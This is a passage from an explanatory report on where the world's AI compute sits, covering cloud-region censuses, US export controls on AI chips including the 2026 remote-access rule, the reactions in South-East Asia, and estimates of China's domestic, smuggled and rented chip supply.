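| Brazil | 5 | 1 | Inference |
| Africa (all in South Africa) | 3 | 1 | Inference |

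Hawkins and colleagues published the second census in 2025, adding three European cloud companies. The nine providers hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of their 225 cloud regions, located in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had training-grade compute and nine had only inference-grade compute. The United States had 26 AI regions, China 22 and the EU 27, while more than 150 countries had none.

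South Africa was still the only African country on the list. In South America only Brazil remained, although the first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Cloud companies may have retired those old chips, or the second census may have used a stricter definition. The EU's rise from 11 to 27 is partly real and partly due to the added European providers. For these reasons, comparing the two censuses is a poor way to measure change over time.

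American companies operated 87 of the AI regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that if sovereignty requires both a domestic site and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a few European countries have it. They add that small local providers outside the census may contribute something.

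The biggest weakness of both censuses is that they record whether a type of chip is available in a region, not how many there are. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret, but the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions usually had more chips of any given type, so the true gap is probably wider than the counts suggest. The first census also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government machines. It lists Finland as a country without AI chips, although LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs, is in Kajaani.

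The 2023 census is also old. Sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so vendors must have sold more than 90% of today's AI compute since then. The table still shows which places cloud companies served first, but its entries are out of date, especially those for the Gulf.

The OECD, which worked with the Oxford researchers, now collects such data automatically. Its software queries seven cloud providers, including Baidu and the Swiss company Exoscale, and records the chips in each availability zone, a smaller unit than a region. The OECD sorts chips into those fit for training, for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), for inference only, and for no AI work. It includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It puts the V100 in the fine-tuning class, so by its standard the Compute South could do more than run finished models. But the data don't show how many chips there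 are, and the top class includes both Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its newer B300.

Export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why Brazil does. The experts in the first study pointed to geography and scale to explain why so much training capacity gathered in the United States. A training run doesn't need to be near its users, so cloud companies save money by building a few very large sites, and they built them where the first big customers were. Later customers elsewhere could send their jobs to the United States with little loss of performance. Companies spread inference chips more widely because services such as voice assistants become annoying if every reply has to cross an ocean. If this account is right, the concentration will not fade just because chips become more plentiful.

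### Why published national shares disagree

Depending on the measure, the American share of the world's compute is anywhere from 20% to more than 70%.

| What the measure counts | Date | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers | 2023 | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 2025 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Speed of known AI supercomputers | July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% |
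| Compute delivered since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | 10% | – |
| Compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% or more | just over 5% | – |

The first two rows count each item equally, despite large differences in size, so the EU matches the United States in cloud regions even though it has only 4% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers. Most TOP500 machines also serve weather forecasting, physics and other science, and were not designed for AI training. Figures for data centres in general include ordinary servers. Synergy Research Group's 54% for the United States, which Richardson and colleagues cite, covers all compute capacity.

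The supercomputer shares are calculated from the Federal Reserve's tables, which add up the systems that Epoch AI could document. Those systems make up perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and the Chinese figure is a lower bound. The customs-based estimate covers much more, so it is the better measure of where compute is located.

Planned clusters distort estimates of each country's share the most. The Federal Reserve also added up announced projects due through 2030, leaving out China for lack of information. Among the remaining countries, the United States had 83% of existing capacity in July 2025, but 54% when planned projects were included. The combined share of countries outside the United States and the EU rose from 12% to 43%. Two-thirds of those countries' planned capacity is listed for 2030, the year the Federal Reserve assigned to some projects that gave no date.

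Rankings that include planned campuses place the Gulf states higher than their running capacity justifies, because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced campuses far larger than anything they had running. The Emirates can therefore rank among the leading compute powers on one list and have no AI chips in the 2023 census. The announcements are evidence of money and intent, but the projects face the same shortages of memory, packaging and grid connections as everyone else's.

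### What a country without compute can and cannot do

A country with little compute can't train a large model at home. A national cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Its researchers also can't repeat a frontier developer's training run to check a published claim, although the same is true of nearly every university in the United States. The NZ Herald reported that countries with little or no AI compute were limited in their ability to do scientific research, grow young companies and keep skilled people.

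Serving large models at home is also difficult. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill thirteen chips, and a service for millions of people needs many such groups. If there are too few chips at home, a ministry or hospital that may not send its records abroad has to use a smaller model. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists slower responses and lost investment as further disadvantages of having no data centres nearby, but it warns governments against treating domestic capacity as a measure of success, since some may do better by renting offshore.

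People in these countries can still use the best models over the internet, as most users everywhere do. They need a connection, a way to pay, and permission from the provider and its government. After the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Developers can also rent foreign chips for training, unless the law requires their data to stay in the country.

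Adapting a small open-weight model takes very little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training costs about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a university wants to adapt a model with 8 billion weights to its country's legal language, using 100 million tokens of court decisions. That takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over three hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 20 million times larger. If the university adjusts only a small part of the weights, the job fits in one chip's memory, and the finished model can run on a good gaming card. No foreign provider can switch the model off, but it will be much less capable than the models the university's staff can use over the internet.

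## How do export controls decide who may buy or rent AI chips?

A chip can be in one country while its owner is from a second and its user from a third. Since November 2026, American export law has regulated location, ownership and use. Before then it covered the first two but largely left use unregulated, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia.

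### How the licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. When the product, destination, customer or use meets certain criteria, these rules usually require the seller to get a licence rather than banning the sale outright. BIS decides each application under a stated review policy. It almost always refuses applications that face a "presumption of denial", while those reviewed case by case have a real chance of approval.

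Whether an AI chip is controlled depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted class, and the H100 scores about 15,800. The regulations also sort destinations into country groups. The most important group for AI chips is D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Macau isn't in the group, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls to it.

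The customer test depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs a licence just as the parent would. Tests based on use generally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of what the buyer will do. American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions.

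Most of these chips come from Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with American design software and factory equipment, so the rule applies to them even if they never enter the United States. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore require US permission. A separate test covers foreign products that contain American parts. These products are ordinarily exempt if the American content makes up no more than 25% of their value, or 10% for some embargoed destinations.

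### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for chips going to China if they had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese companies the A800 and later the H800, which kept the processing speed of its restricted chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

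A year later BIS dropped the criterion for link speed and added a threshold for performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the National Law Review, the new threshold was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres is far below the TPP limit of 4,800, but three of them together exceed it. The chip still needs a licence because its performance density is 10, above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The same rule extended licence requirements to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, because BIS feared that chips would reach China through them.

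Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. By that measure it was 15% as fast as the H100. But TPP ignores memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much better at running language models than you would expect from its TPP.

In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) going to China. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new product classifications and an extension of the controls to more goods made outside the United States. South Korean companies make most HBM, so the licence requirement would have done little without that extension.

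All these measures concerned China and the countries through which it might obtain chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, covered the whole world in three tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, whose companies could buy almost freely. Countries under arms embargo made up the third and stayed largely shut out. Everyone else was in the middle tier, where the default cap for a country was 790 million TPP in total through 2027:

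790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Companies could get more chips by qualifying as "validated end users", which meant accepting security and reporting conditions. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes another exception, for small purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each owner of the chips. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for most universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights.

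Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

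Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS made this official in January with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that moved chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X falls just within the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The rule also caps a product's total shipments to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

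The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of permission to install H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. This may be because H200s in Shanghai would be subject to the volume cap and other conditions. But a Chinese company that wanted to use chips in Kuala Lumpur could more simply rent them from somebody else.

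### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting chips had been legal because BIS did not regard it as exporting. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside the regulations, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip did not move, and the customer received only the results of a computation.

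The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It leaves much of the old interpretation in place and regulates the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone who exports or re-exports a restricted chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

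This requirement applies to data centres in any country except, apparently, the United States, where nobody has to export a chip to supply one. A data centre in Norway, for example, comes under the rule if it rents enough compute to a Chinese developer. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) is misleading on this point because it describes restrictions on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

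"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Such a cluster is small by current standards. At the H100's launch price, the chips would have cost about $26 million, and they would draw roughly a megawatt before cooling. Five racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the H100's rated speed, would exceed the limit. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. BIS's threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs for training. It is also less than half the annual small-purchase allowance in the Diffusion Rule.

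TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. As the rule is written, renting 800 H100s for one hour exceeds the threshold but renting 700 for a year does not, although the second customer gets about 7,700 times as much computing.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network, according to an alert from another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run a separate copy of a finished model at every site, so the threshold is likely to hinder training more than inference.

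The rule also leaves unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Its introduction refers in some passages to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 200 H100s, the total is far above the limit, but no single tenant comes near it. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the aggregation method key subjects for industry comments.

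The duty to obtain a licence continues after delivery. If a data centre that once served only Malaysian customers starts to provide significant compute to a Chinese customer, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The usual allowance for products with little American content doesn't apply, so a foreign server with one restricted American chip inside is covered, however little the chip contributes to its value.

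BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the posts and products that social media companies and online shops show their users. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. Chinese internet companies run very large recommender systems, so the exemption spares much ordinary business. But it makes enforcement harder, because the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running.

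BIS gave data centres that already had large Chinese customers when it published the rule 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. Those without one "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS's main threat is to cut off future chip shipments. Data centres that need no more American chips have less to fear, but few are in that position because each generation is much faster than the last. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable assertions in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which may worry operators more than the deadline does.

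### The five countries and the American exemption

The rule also requires a licence for any restricted chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

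Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence under this part of the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence for chips it will use to serve a large Chinese customer.

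Some hypothetical cases show how the tests combine.

| Who wants the chips, and for what | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company, H200s for a site in China | Yes, with case-by-case review if the sale meets the January conditions |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary, H200s for its own site in Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company, to serve Malaysian hospitals | Yes, since November |
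| An American cloud company in Malaysia, to serve the same hospitals | No, if the supplier files the reports |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia, to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November, with case-by-case review |
| A Norwegian company in Norway, to rent 500 H100s to that developer | No, because 500 is below the threshold |

Malaysia's own companies now face paperwork and delay that their American competitors avoid. American firms are probably easier for BIS to check on, and it can punish them at home. But the exemption gives the five governments a reason to accept American-owned data centres when they would prefer domestic ones, and many of them consider a domestic operator part of sovereign compute.

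Export controls also require foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. This stops customers from ordering AI chips under a harmless description. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for another purpose may therefore find it harder to get the chip made.

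BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It kept an exception that lets manufacturers move chips between production steps, and it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That scope lets the US government regulate a chip shipped from Taiwan to any country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may amend the rule afterwards. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan,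 "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau must now interpret and enforce a text that other officials wrote while Washington was divided over how hard to press China, so companies have reason to expect further changes.

### Reactions in South-East Asia, industry and Congress

Malaysia has a lot at stake. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), or 35% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Two days after Washington announced its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks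 US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

The rule has proved harder to enforce than to endorse. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying Nvidia's advanced chips and had asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Licence applications should eventually give American officials much of this information for new shipments, but they won't show where older chips have gone.

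The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit on Malaysia's cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted an American condition that chips US companies produce in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market. This dispute is about factories, while the November rule, on which Malaysia has promised to cooperate, mainly covers chips entering data centres.

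Washington followed the rule on 24 November by adding seven entities to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. They are Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company said on 15 November that it complied with all applicable laws. Malaysia's investment authority told data centres not to host the seven entities, lease space to them or provide them with services. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company would.

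The rule can't account for the whole slump, because lenders had become nervous before it appeared. Bankers told Teoh on 13 November that they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The smuggling investigation and rumours of new controls were evidently enough to frighten them. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never appear, partly because operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers who had not yet come.

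By 4 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Delayed contracts may go ahead once BIS grants licences, so the total probably overstates the lasting loss. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep inference abroad, as one would predict from a threshold that customers can avoid by spreading their work over many small sites. Nvidia, which had strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule, declined to comment on the new rule.

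John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". The House had already voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. A statute would be harder for a court or a later administration to reverse than a reinterpretation. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved the same month, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Other members have proposed making chips report their location. Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

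### Controls by American allies and by China

The United States depends on other governments to restrict the machines that make chips. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced models of the previous generation, and it widened that requirement a year later. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In its December 2024 rule, BIS exempted equipment from these two countries from some of the new American restrictions because they had their own controls. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them.

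China has responded partly by refusing chips that the US government allows it to buy. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and in the following months they discouraged or barred large technology companies from buying several of its products. They also told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. When the United States made it possible to export the H200 to China in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to stop the chip from entering. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch for a few big companies. Chinese officials appear to want enough American chips to keep their AI companies competitive, but not so many that Huawei loses its customers.

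China's control of minerals gives it stronger leverage. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use in some specialised chips. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced the HBM controls, China banned exports of both to the United States. In October 2025 it announced a broader rule modelled on the US foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value, and China would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for the most advanced chips. This would have given China a say over factories in Taiwan and South Korea, as the American rule does for the United States.

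Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium and germanium until 27 November. Both dates fell within three weeks of the American remote-access rule, which Washington announced as Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

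## Have the chip restrictions held China back?

China has far less compute than the United States, yet its companies release models only months behind the best American ones. Supporters of export controls emphasise the compute shortage, while critics emphasise the models. A useful first step in judging who is right is to count the chips China makes and those it gets from abroad.

### What Huawei can make

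Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it would make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before. They amount to 880,000 H100e, against 23 million for Nvidia. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast:

(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 H100e ÷ 0.59 H100e) ≈ 26

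Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million figure by working out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each of its sources.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and earlier smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
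| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips have no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can produce in quantity. Slow memory matters less in the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's prompt and arithmetic is the main limit, but it greatly slows the second stage, when the chip must fetch the model's weights again and again to write the answer. Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage. It probably wouldn't have split its main product this way if it could get enough HBM.

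The shortage is about to get worse. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and on supplies from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC. CXMT is forecast to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

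Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and this purely domestic supply into two factors, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from memory. By 2028 CXMT will have closed much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips will have pulled further ahead. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Larger dies could compensate, but more of them would have defects. For the Ascend 950, Huawei instead cut each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 mm², probably to get more working ones.

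Several things could improve Huawei's position. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry grew much faster than analysts expect, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on another, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030. Measured by memory bandwidth, which is a better guide to inference, Huawei's domestic supply rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

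Epoch AI's least reliable input is its figure for smuggled memory, which is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products. But the gap is so large that even a big error in that figure would make little difference.

Huawei runs a data centre full of its own chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Horinger has grown fourfold since June 2025. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, whereas a cluster of actual H100s needs about 1.25. China can probably tolerate that inefficiency, because it can build power stations faster than it can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

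### What China gets from abroad

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up every source it could find. It estimated that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, about an eighth of the world's total at the time.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
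| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By these medians, more than half of China's compute came from chips that its companies smuggled in or rented abroad. American law prohibited the smuggling throughout but barely restricted the renting until November 2026. China's experience so far is therefore a poor test of what the current rules would do if the United States could enforce them.

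Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers publish accounts. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 make up almost half of the total. ChinaTalk left out the H200 because orders were still waiting for approval when it published. At the end of November 2026, Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that Nvidia had halted shipments of the H200's chip family and that companies which had planned to use it for inference were having to reconsider. It is unclear how many H200s arrived before the halt, but 100,000 of them would raise ChinaTalk's total by less than 4%, because an H200 has the same rated speed as an H100.

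Smuggling is much harder to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the compute in the country. Epoch AI combined one estimate from the export side with another from the Chinese market.

For the export side, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all diverted compute, with 25% as the middle value. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. For example, if 150,000 H100e from the known cases really did reach China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate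 of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the known amount. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, which Bloomberg found had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 in its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Epoch AI allows for that possibility by letting Megaspeed's contribution fall to zero.

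For the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, reassuringly close to the 530,000 from the export side. Averaging the two estimates narrowed the spread, so the combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either range. That narrowing would be justified if the two estimates' errors were independent, but both draw on some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch AI's range.

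Earlier estimates of chip smuggling agree fairly well, but they have too much in common for that agreement to be strong confirmation. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and made its own estimate for 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for counting dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when a single new case, the Supermicro indictment, became public.

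ChinaTalk calls the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad "the mother of all uncertainties". To estimate it, ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster, such as one in Johor that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and then applied a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. It also doubts that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That reason seems mistaken, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. China's own restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

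The day after the supply-side count appeared, Nick Corvino made a separate estimate in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, working from what Chinese AI companies do with their chips. He calculated that inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Allowing for quiet hours and adding a pool of chips for training brought this to 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any one time:

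558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two totals match only if the 20% is about right. The answer would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Twenty per cent is also surprisingly low for companies that pay smugglers a premium for more chips. Some of the idle chips are in transit or awaiting installation, but if Chinese companies use most of what they have, either the supply-side count is too high or Corvino has missed a lot of demand.

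### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023 every frontier model has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI's index of results on many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about six months behind and certainly at least four.

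Other figures suggest that the gap has almost gone. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best models of the two countries, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of several months. If one model passes 96% of a test and another 93%, the weaker one fails almost twice as often. A lag in months is easier to interpret, though models now improve more in a month than they did in 2023. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones, but Epoch AI compares that gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

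The gap also varies by skill. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so CAISI gives that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they don't cover any models the companies keep private.

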